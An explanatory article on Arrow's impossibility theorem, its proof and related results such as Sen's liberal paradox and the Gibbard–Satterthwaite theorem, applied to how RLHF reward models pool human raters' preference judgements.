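# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the combining of ranked preferences in machine learning systems

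## What does it mean to combine many people's rankings, and where do machine learning systems do it?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow (1921–2017) published it in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking while meeting a few conditions that look mild, such as respecting unanimous preferences. The theorem also comes up in machine learning, because developers train chatbots on many people's judgements of which answer is better and rank competing models by public vote. Search engineers face a similar problem when they merge several ranked lists into one.

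### Rankings, profiles and aggregation rules

Suppose several people, called *raters*, each order the same *options* from best to worst. They might be voters ordering candidates, or paid annotators ordering a chatbot's possible answers. A *ranking* compares every pair of options, with ties allowed, and is *transitive*, meaning that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It does not record how strongly the rater prefers one option to another.

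A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each rater. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that assigns a collective preference to every profile it accepts. Arrow called such a procedure a "social welfare function" when the collective preference is itself a ranking. People choose a rule before they know what the raters think, so it must cover profiles that may never occur. With ties allowed, three options can be ranked in 13 ways, so even three raters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

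The mapping from profiles to outcomes defines an aggregation rule. The instructions that produce the mapping are irrelevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, so two quite different sets of instructions can produce the same rule. A training procedure can therefore be an aggregation rule even if nobody thought of it as a vote.

### Pairwise majority and the Borda count

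The most natural rule is probably *pairwise majority*. Take the options two at a time, and count A as collectively preferred to B if more raters prefer A to B than B to A. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found the trouble with it. His example needs only three raters:

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. If the majority preference were transitive, the group would prefer A to C, but raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this circular preference a *majority cycle*. The inconsistency comes from combining the three rankings, since each rater's own ranking is consistent. The cycle also leaves the group with no obvious choice, because whichever option it picks, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative to it. There is therefore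 no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes.

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favoured a points system. Under the *Borda count*, an option earns one point each time a rater ranks it above another option. With four options and no ties, a rater's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. The collective ranking orders the options by total points, so it cannot contain a cycle. In Condorcet's example, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so all three tie with 3 points.

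The two rules can also part ways when there is no cycle at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 raters and four options:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. The Borda totals are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D, so B is the Borda winner. B loses to C by one vote but makes up the points against D, which all 21 raters rank below B. The rules also disagree about the bottom two, since 13 of the 21 raters prefer D to A but A has more Borda points. Both rules still have defenders among voting theorists, more than two centuries after Condorcet and Borda began the argument.

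Condorcet, Borda and most of their successors studied how particular rules behaved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule might reasonably need, and asked which procedures for reaching a collective ranking have them all, whatever the raters' preferences. He did this work as a graduate student and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1972.

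### How RLHF pools raters' choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of training a machine learning system on pooled preferences. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them.

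A rater then sees a prompt with two responses and chooses one. Some early projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale between the two responses, but used only which response they preferred for training. Developers pool the choices and fit a *reward model* to them. This is usually another copy of the language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for how good a response is. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts.

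Finally, the language model writes responses to a further batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. At this stage researchers call the language model the *policy*: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training pushes it to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

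where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. When β is small, a slight gap in reward can shift a great deal of probability from one response to another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, draw the consequence that a minor-looking error in combining preferences can become a large change in what the model does.

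RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's account, current to November 2026, also covers direct preference optimization, a variant that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. AI models now supply many of the preference labels that people once did. Frontier laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though how much of it goes into the latest models is unknown.

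### From a reward gap to a probability

To fit a reward model, developers need an assumption that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2.5 and B a reward of 1.5, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons with B. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

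Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, developers minimise the logistic loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater who chose A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who chose B adds 1.31. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A and there are no other data, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(70/30), about 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 70% that a rater chooses A. The result is the same whichever 70 raters chose A.

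This works with two responses, but Condorcet's problem can arise with three. Because each response gets a single score, the ranking is always transitive. If r(A) is higher than r(B) and r(B) is higher than r(C), then r(A) is higher than r(C), regardless of which one raters prefer when they compare A and C directly.

Suppose Condorcet's three rankings belong to three equally large groups of raters. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, so A's reward should exceed B's by log 2, about 0.69. B's should exceed C's by the same amount, and C's should exceed A's. No three rewards can satisfy all three conditions, because the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B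 and of B with C, the best fit puts A 1.39 above C and predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses Condorcet's paradox to make the same criticism of RLHF, that its solution depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

So the fitting step settles disagreements between raters. It combines many people's preferences into one ranking, which is aggregation even if the engineers think of it as curve fitting. The raters only choose between some of the pairs and never submit full rankings, which complicates the comparison with Arrow's setting. Halpern and colleagues show that under idealised conditions the resulting ranking matches the Borda count's.

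### Noise, or a real difference

How much any of this matters depends on why raters disagree. Condorcet's 1785 essay already contained the materials for two opposite views.

One is his jury theorem, which assumes that each juror has the same better-than-even chance of judging correctly whether a defendant is guilty, and that jurors err independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Disagreement here is noise around one right answer, and pooling enough votes removes it. The usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model similarly assumes that each response has one underlying strength, which raters' choices reflect imperfectly. Many developers go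 further and replace several raters' labels with the majority label before training, which discards how divided the raters were.

Condorcet's cycle belongs to the other view. Nobody in the three-rater example has made a mistake, and adding more raters with the same mix of preferences would not remove the cycle. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence. Another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater from Sabah who prefers the second answer is not making an error.

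Real preference data suggest that not all disagreement between raters is noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least three raters for every pair of responses. Excluding slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. More than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

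These proportions depend on the researchers' judgments of why raters disagreed, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately. A preference for short answers is far from a moral or political conviction, but it is still a preference, and averaging does not reveal the correct length. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed.

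Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three participants and three responses for each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. This headline figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random approvals at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The conclusion gets stronger support from the participants' written reasons, some of which give coherent local or cultural grounds for a response that lost.

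In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add a possibility that fits neither view, which is that some raters have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the noise interpretation for many comparisons where one response is clearly better, and doubt it most for value-laden judgements such as harmfulness. In an experiment on existing rating data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A better aggregation rule would not fix such data, because the problem is in the individual ratings.

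## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why is it true?

Arrow's theorem assumes that every rater has a consistent ranking and reports it accurately. Even then, pairwise majority can produce a cycle, and Arrow proved that any rule that avoids cycles gives up something else most people would want.

### The five conditions

The set of three or more options and the finite number of raters are fixed, while the raters' preferences can vary. x ≻ᵢ y means that rater i strictly prefers x to y, and x ≻ y means that the collective preference puts x strictly above y. The conditions below are in the form that became standard after the 1963 second edition of Arrow's book.

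- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every profile (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) in which each Rᵢ is a ranking of the options. Raters may have any rankings at all, in any combination.
- *Social ordering*: for every profile it accepts, the rule produces a ranking, perhaps with ties. The collective preference never contains a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if x ≻ᵢ y for every rater i, then x ≻ y. When everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
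- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no rater i for whom x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y in every profile and for every pair of options. Nobody's strict preferences always prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or independence for short: if every rater orders x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the collective ranking also orders x and y the same way in both. Only the raters' preferences between x and y can affect the collective order of x and y.

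In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow called such conditions value judgements that people could question.

Unrestricted domain is too strong a requirement when people know in advance that some preferences will never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, each of whom cares only about the size of their own slice, so a rule for them need not cover someone who wants less pie. The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, that raters can rank any three of the options in every possible way.

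Arrow later argued for a social ordering on the grounds that, without one, a group's choice can depend on which options it compares first. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a committee runs two heats and then a final between the winners. If the heats are A against B and B against C, A and B reach the final and A wins. If the first heat is instead A against C, C and B reach the final and B wins.

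Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute unanimity. His 1950 paper derived unanimity from independence and two other assumptions. The first is that rising in people's rankings never lowers an option in the collective ranking. The second is that no collective preference is fixed regardless of what people want.

### What independence demands

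Independence is the hardest of the five to understand, because it compares two profiles. In the table below, the first profile is Condorcet's example. The second differs only in where the raters put B.

| Rater | First profile | Second profile | Prefers, between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, both times |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, both times |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, both times |

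Each rater orders A and C the same way in both profiles, so independence requires the collective order of A and C to be the same in both. Pairwise majority meets this requirement, since C beats A by two votes to one each time. The Borda count violates it, because all three options tie with 3 points in the first profile, but in the second B has 4 points, C has 3 and A has 2, which puts C above A.

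The Borda count can reverse the order of two options in this way. Suppose one rater ranks four options A, B, C, D and two raters rank them B, A, C, D. B leads A by 8 points to 7. If the first rater now moves B from second place to last, B drops to 6 points and A leads, even though all three raters still order A and B as before.

Independence is different from the requirement that removing an option should not change the order of the others, but readers often confuse the two. Arrow's own illustration adds to the confusion. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their lists. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and a third ranks them C, D, A, B. Under the Borda count, A beats C by 7 points to 5. If B dies and the officials recount the lists without B, A and C tie with 4 points each, even though every voter ranked B below A.

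In this story the list of candidates changes while the preferences stay the same, whereas independence is about what happens when preferences change and the list stays the same. A rule can satisfy one requirement without the other. For example, the officials could calculate the Borda ranking from the voters' full rankings and then cross out the dead candidate. The survivors would keep their order, but the rule would still violate independence. Scholars disagree about whether Arrow confused the two ideas, and about whether a good rule should satisfy independence.

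### The theorem, and the case of two raters

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and finitely many raters, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Any rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and independence therefore has a dictator.

The difficulty arises even with two raters. One fair rule would be to declare a tie between any two options that they order differently. Suppose rater 1 ranks the options A, B, C and rater 2 ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so unanimity puts A above B. They disagree about B and C, so B and C tie. Since A is above B and B ties with C, transitivity puts A above C. But the raters also disagree about A and C, so the rule requires A and C to tie.

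So not every disagreement can end in a tie, and one rater must sometimes prevail over the other on at least one pair of options. Arrow's 1950 paper shows that a rater who prevails on one pair must prevail on every other pair too, and so is a dictator.

### The proof

The standard proof, which works for any number of raters, looks at groups whose shared preferences determine the collective ranking. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) organises it around two lemmas, one that extends a group's control from one pair of options to all pairs and one that passes this control to a smaller group within it. The proof shows that if all the raters' rankings are strict (free of ties), any rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and independence has a dictator.

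Step 1 defines two terms. A group G is *decisive* for A over B if A ≻ B in every profile where all its members prefer A to B, whatever the other raters prefer. G is *weakly decisive* for A over B if A ≻ B in every profile where all its members prefer A to B and all other raters prefer B to A. Weak decisiveness seems much weaker, since it covers only one way of dividing the raters. A single profile is also enough to establish it. If the raters divide this way in one profile and A ≻ B, independence implies that A ≻ B in every profile with the same division, because each rater orders A and B the same way in all of them.

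Step 2 shows that a group with weak decisiveness over one pair is decisive over every pair. Let G be weakly decisive for A over B, and take any profile P in which all members of G prefer A to C. Now build a new profile Q by moving B:

| Raters | Ranking in Q |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A, B, C |
| Everyone else | B first, then A and C in the same order as in P |

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept Q. In Q, the members of G prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, so A ≻ B by weak decisiveness. Every rater prefers B to C, so B ≻ C by unanimity. Social ordering makes the collective preference transitive, so A ≻ C. Since every rater orders A and C the same way in Q as in P, independence implies A ≻ C in P. P could have been any profile in which G's members prefer A to C, so G is decisive for A over C.

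A similar construction shows that G is decisive for C over B. Take any profile in which G's members prefer C to B. Let them rank the three options C, A, B, and let everyone else put A last and keep B and C in their original order. Then C ≻ A by unanimity and A ≻ B by weak decisiveness, so C ≻ B by transitivity. By independence, C ≻ B also holds in the original profile.

Alternating the two constructions extends G's control from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, C over A, C over B, and finally back to A over B, this time however the other raters rank A and B. If there are more than three options, the same steps can bring in any of them, and the options not used in a step can be placed at the bottom of every ranking in Q.

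Surprisingly, control over one comparison becomes control over all of them. This happens because transitivity ties the group's order of A and C to how the group ranks each against B, while independence prevents anyone's opinion of B from affecting that order.

Step 3 shows that any decisive group of two or more raters contains a smaller decisive group. Split such a group G into two parts, H and K, each with at least one member, and consider Condorcet's example with groups in place of individuals:

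| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | A, B, C |
| K | B, C, A |
| Everyone outside G | C, A, B |

Unrestricted domain again ensures that the rule accepts this profile. All members of H and K prefer B to C, and together they are decisive, so B ≻ C. By social ordering, the collective ranking must also compare A with B, which leaves two cases:

- If B ≻ A, then K has got its way against everyone else, since only K's members prefer B to A. By independence K is weakly decisive for B over A, and by step 2 it is decisive over every pair.
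- If A is above B or level with it, then A ≻ C by transitivity. Only H's members prefer A to C, so by independence H is weakly decisive for A over C, and by step 2 it is decisive over every pair.

Step 4 applies step 3 repeatedly to reduce the decisive group to one person. By unanimity, the group of all raters is decisive, and each use of step 3 gives a smaller decisive group inside the previous one. Because the number of raters is finite, the process must end with a single rater who is decisive over every pair. That rater is a dictator, so the rule fails non-dictatorship. With 1,000 raters, splitting the group as evenly as possible each time takes at most ten rounds.

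Allowing raters to have ties barely changes the argument. If a rater outside G is indifferent between A and C in P, the new profile Q copies the tie. Banning ties in raters' rankings does not avoid the theorem, since the proof above used only strict rankings. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves that when raters' rankings are strict, a rule that meets the other conditions can never output a tie, so it must rank A or B above the other even if the raters are evenly split.

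*A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) lists more than a dozen other proofs, including some that logicians wrote for computers to check. One popular proof starts with every rater preferring B to A, then switches the raters one at a time to preferring A to B. At some point the collective preference changes, and further argument shows that the rater whose switch changed it is a dictator. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) adapts the lemma in step 2 to machine learning, proving a probabilistic version for procedures that use only a sample of a population's preferences.

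### Rules that fail only one condition

None of the five conditions is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that fails it and meets the other four.

Each of these three rules violates only one of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, the Borda count violates independence, and always copying one particular rater's ranking violates non-dictatorship. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, also makes this point about the Borda count.

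A fixed ranking puts A above B and B above C whatever the raters think. It violates only unanimity, because it still puts A above B when everyone prefers B to A. It satisfies independence because the collective preference never changes. Arrow called this the Platonic case, after philosophers who held that the social good exists independently of what anyone desires.

Suppose we drop unrestricted domain and require that, in every allowed set of rankings, at least two of three raters have the same strict ranking. Pairwise majority then always reproduces the shared ranking, so no cycle can arise, and there is no dictator as long as each rater is sometimes in the minority. Majority rule can also avoid cycles without two raters agreeing fully. It does so when an odd number of raters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that the options lie along a line and each rater likes them less the further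 they are from a favourite point.

The table below adds three familiar rules. *Copeland's rule* scores each option by the number of others it beats in head-to-head majority votes, minus the number that beat it. *Plurality* orders options by how many raters put them first. *Instant runoff* repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places among those remaining, and ranks options higher the longer they last. The entries assume strict rankings, at least three raters, and at least three options.

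| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Social ordering | Unanimity | Independence | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One rater's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
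| Fixed ranking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority, if two of three raters always agree | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two profiles used earlier to explain independence show that Copeland's rule, plurality and instant runoff all violate it. Like the Borda count, each produces a three-way tie in the first profile and ranks C above A in the second.

Plurality and instant runoff both fail unanimity. Suppose every rater ranks the options in the order C, A, B. Under plurality, A and B tie because neither has any first places, even though everyone prefers A to B. They also tie under instant runoff if the rule eliminates all the options with the lowest count together, since both leave in the first round. This problem affects only the lower places, so neither rule can pick a winner that everyone ranks below some other option.

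### Why two options are different

The theorem does not apply when there are only two options. Pairwise majority then meets all five conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options and there is no third option whose ranking could affect the choice between the other two.

Other rules meet the five conditions too, such as one that declares a tie unless two thirds of the raters agree. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, worked out what is special about majority rule. It is the only rule for two options with all of these properties:

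- *Anonymity*: it treats all raters alike, so exchanging two raters' preferences makes no difference. This is stronger than non-dictatorship, which allows some raters to count for more than others.
- *Neutrality*: it treats both options alike.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if A is level with B or ahead of it, and a rater then changes their mind in A's favour, A comes out strictly ahead.

Grossi gives a short argument for an odd number of raters with no ties. Take five raters, and suppose a rule makes A the winner when two raters prefer A and three prefer B. Because the rule treats raters and options alike, the smaller side must win every three-to-two split. If one of B's supporters then switches to A, A has three supporters and B has two, so A loses because it gained a supporter. The same reasoning rules out a win by a minority of any other size.

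May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule between two options. With three or more options, applying majority rule to every pair (pairwise majority) can produce Condorcet's cycle.

### Why the number of raters must be finite

The last step of the proof requires a finite number of raters. With infinitely many, decisive groups could keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person. All five conditions are then compatible. Peter Fishburn published this result in 1970, and Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, notes that Julian Blau had apparently known it in 1960 but did not publish a proof.

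Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the exception in 1972. They showed that under any rule that meets the conditions other than non-dictatorship, the decisive groups form what mathematicians call an *ultrafilter*:

- The group of all raters is decisive.
- Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive.
- The raters whom two decisive groups have in common also form a decisive group.
- If the raters divide into two groups, exactly one of the groups is decisive.

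When there are finitely many raters, exactly one rater belongs to every decisive group, and that rater is decisive alone. When there are infinitely many, there may be no such rater, and everyone else can then overrule any finite group. For example, if there is one rater for each whole number, the first million can all prefer A to B and still lose if everyone else prefers B to A. The decisive groups still narrow toward a single point, but that point does not correspond to any actual rater. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) discusses such rules as "invisible dictatorships".

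This exception would not be useful even with infinitely many raters. Proving that such rules exist for every infinite set of raters requires adding some form of the axiom of choice to the other usual axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Eastaugh also describes a result by the economist H. Reiju Mihara about a society with one rater for each whole number, in which the only groups that matter are those whose members a computer could identify. Any rule without a dictator for this society would contain enough information to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve because it requires determining whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops.

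### Common misreadings

The theorem concerns how a rule behaves across all possible profiles, so it does not imply that every vote goes wrong. Pairwise majority gives a good ranking whenever the majority preferences are transitive, and Arrow noted in 1950 that only some patterns of preference produce the voting paradox. A violation of independence is a difference between a rule's results for two profiles, only one of which describes what the raters actually think, so it cannot be found in a single profile.

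The theorem also does not imply that all rules are equally bad. The table above shows only whether a rule ever fails a condition, not how often it fails or how much harm results. A fixed ranking ignores everyone's preferences, yet it fails only one condition, the same number as the Borda count, which uses them all. Plurality fails two, but few people would choose a fixed ranking over it. The theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it may not apply to a rule that uses scores or grades.

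"Dictator" is the most confusing term in the theorem. It means a rater whose strict preferences prevail in every profile the rule accepts. Matching the collective ranking in one profile does not make a rater a dictator, since the rater may simply agree with the majority about everything.

A dictator in Arrow's sense does not always have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting nearest. When he joins a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority, he and his neighbour always have the same ranking, so they always outvote the third member. Zelig's strict preferences therefore prevail in every profile that can arise, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only copies his neighbour.

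Zelig's case depends on a restricted domain, because some combinations of preferences never occur on his committee. If the rule must handle every profile, a dictator's preferences prevail even when all the other raters disagree. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of "dictator", but the dictator need not have sought the position or know about it. If a program collects rankings from 100 raters but, because of a bug, always returns rater 17's, rater 17 is a dictator.

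## What do the related impossibility theorems add?

No rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions, so the natural next step is to weaken one or to ask for less than a full ranking. Later theorems show that most of these changes achieve little. The most important of these theorems for machine learning concerns people who misreport their preferences, a possibility Arrow's theorem leaves out.

### Requiring only strict preferences to be transitive

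Social ordering requires ties as well as strict preferences to be transitive, so it rules out declaring a tie whenever two raters disagree. That rule can put A above B but tie C with both. This result contains no cycle, and a group could accept it. Suppose, then, that only strict collective preferences must be transitive.

This weaker condition preserves one benefit of a social ordering, which is that the group's choice doesn't depend on which options it compares first. The economist Charles Plott showed this in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen had already found a rule that meets the weaker condition and Arrow's other four, though he did not expect people to like it.

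The philosopher Allan Gibbard explained why in a paper written in 1969 and published in 2014. Every such rule is an *oligarchy*, in which the shared strict preferences of a group of raters, the oligarchs, always prevail. Any oligarch who prefers B to A can also prevent the collective preference from putting A above B. Gibbard called these rules "liberum veto oligarchies", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions.

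The proof reuses step 2 of the proof of Arrow's theorem, which needs only strict preferences to be transitive. A group that is weakly decisive over one pair is therefore still decisive over every pair. Let G and H be two decisive groups, and consider this profile:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | A, B, C |
| In G only | C, A, B |
| In H only | B, C, A |
| In neither | C, B, A |

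Everyone in G prefers A to B, so A ≻ B. Everyone in H prefers B to C, so B ≻ C, and by transitivity A ≻ C. Only the raters in both groups prefer A to C, so by independence and step 2 they form a decisive group themselves. (There must be at least one such rater, because otherwise everyone would prefer C to A and unanimity would require C ≻ A.)

Any two decisive groups therefore overlap in a decisive group. With finitely many raters, the smallest decisive group lies inside all the others, and its members are the oligarchs. Each oligarch has a veto. If all rankings are strict and an oligarch prefers A to B, the result cannot be B ≻ A, because the raters who prefer B to A would then be a decisive group without that oligarch, and every decisive group contains all the oligarchs.

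A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. A rule that treats all raters alike must make every rater an oligarch, so a single objection prevents a strict preference. Such a rule would produce no strict preference on the 39% of MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed, and adding more raters could raise that share but not lower it.

### Dropping unanimity

A fixed ranking meets every condition except unanimity, but it ignores the raters. The economist Robert Wilson asked in 1972 what else becomes possible without unanimity. Suppose a rule meets unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, and never fixes one option strictly above another regardless of what the raters think. Wilson proved that with three or more options there are only three possibilities:

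- The rule ties all the options in every profile.
- The rule has a dictator.
- The rule has a reverse dictator, a rater whose every strict preference the collective ranking turns upside down.

Fixing some comparisons in advance allows slightly more rules. The options then fall into tiers whose order never changes, and Wilson's three possibilities apply within any tier of three or more options. A tier of two can use any rule that works for two options. For example, a rule could always put A and B above C and D, then use majority votes to order A against B and C against D. This rule has no dictator and fails only unanimity, but it would put A above D even if everyone preferred D.

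### Giving each person one private decision

Sen proved in 1970 that unanimity also conflicts with a modest form of individual freedom. Suppose that at least two people each have one private matter, a pair of options for which the group must prefer whichever option that person prefers. No rule can meet this condition, respect unanimity, accept every profile and always avoid cycles.

Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

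| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it, prude reads it, libertine reads it |
| Libertine | prude reads it, libertine reads it, nobody reads it |

The prude gets to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, and prefers that nobody read it, so the group ranks "nobody" above "prude". The libertine likewise gets to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, and prefers to read it, so the group ranks "libertine" above "nobody". Both people prefer "prude" to "libertine", so unanimity requires the group to rank "prude" above "libertine". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, it ranks another one higher.

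The two private matters need not share an option. Let one person decide between A and B and another between C and D. Suppose the first ranks the options D, A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. Then A ≻ B and C ≻ D because each person decides their own pair, while B ≻ C and D ≻ A by unanimity. Any other people can share the first person's ranking without changing the result.

This proof never uses independence, so dropping that condition does not avoid the impossibility. The Borda count, for instance, satisfies unanimity and never produces cycles, so it cannot guarantee two people their private decisions. Allowing intransitive ties does not help either, because the cycle in the proof consists of strict preferences.

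Sen thought the example counted against unanimity. Both people want the prude, rather than the libertine, to read the book, but this is partly because each wants to control what the other reads. It is not obvious that a group should act on such wishes. Other philosophers and economists have replied that people can waive their rights, so the two could agree that the prude will read it. Critics of RLHF have used Sen's theorem as well as Arrow's.

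### Choosing only a winner

Often nobody needs a full ranking. An election may need only a winner, and a chatbot needs only one answer to a question. Asking only for a winner avoids the requirement Arrow's theorem places on collective rankings but leads to a different problem.

A rule is *manipulable* if, in some profile, a rater can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking, and *strategyproof* if this can never happen. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a deterministic rule picks one winner from every profile, and at least three options can win, then the rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. Dictatorial here means that one rater's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

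The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the earlier example of the Borda count violating independence also illustrates manipulation. In that example, rater 1 ranks the options A, B, C, D, and raters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D.

| Rankings submitted | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Rater 1 submits A, C, D, B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Raters 2 and 3 respond with B, C, D, A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

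Rater 1 prefers A to B, and makes A win instead of B by moving B to last place. If the other two notice and move A to last place, B and C tie, even though all three raters really prefer both A and B to C.

Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed similar methods centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and rid themselves of sin.

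Rater 1 can help A while still ranking A above B only because the rule violates independence. The general link between independence and manipulation also gives a way to prove the theorem from Arrow's.

We can build a collective ranking from a strategyproof rule under which every option can win. To compare A and B, we move both to the top of every rater's ranking, keep each rater's order of the two, and see which one the rule picks. No other option can win, because such a rule never picks an option when every rater prefers the same alternative to it. The resulting ranking satisfies independence.

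Suppose every rater orders A and B the same way in two profiles, but A wins the comparison in the first and B wins it in the second. Replace the first set of rankings with the second, one rater at a time. At some point, one rater's change makes the winner switch from A to B. That rater orders A and B the same way before and after the change:

- If the rater prefers B, then someone whose true ranking is the old one can gain by submitting the new one.
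- If the rater prefers A, then someone whose true ranking is the new one can gain by submitting the old one.

Either way the rule is manipulable, which contradicts the assumption. A similar argument shows that the collective ranking is transitive. It also respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule.

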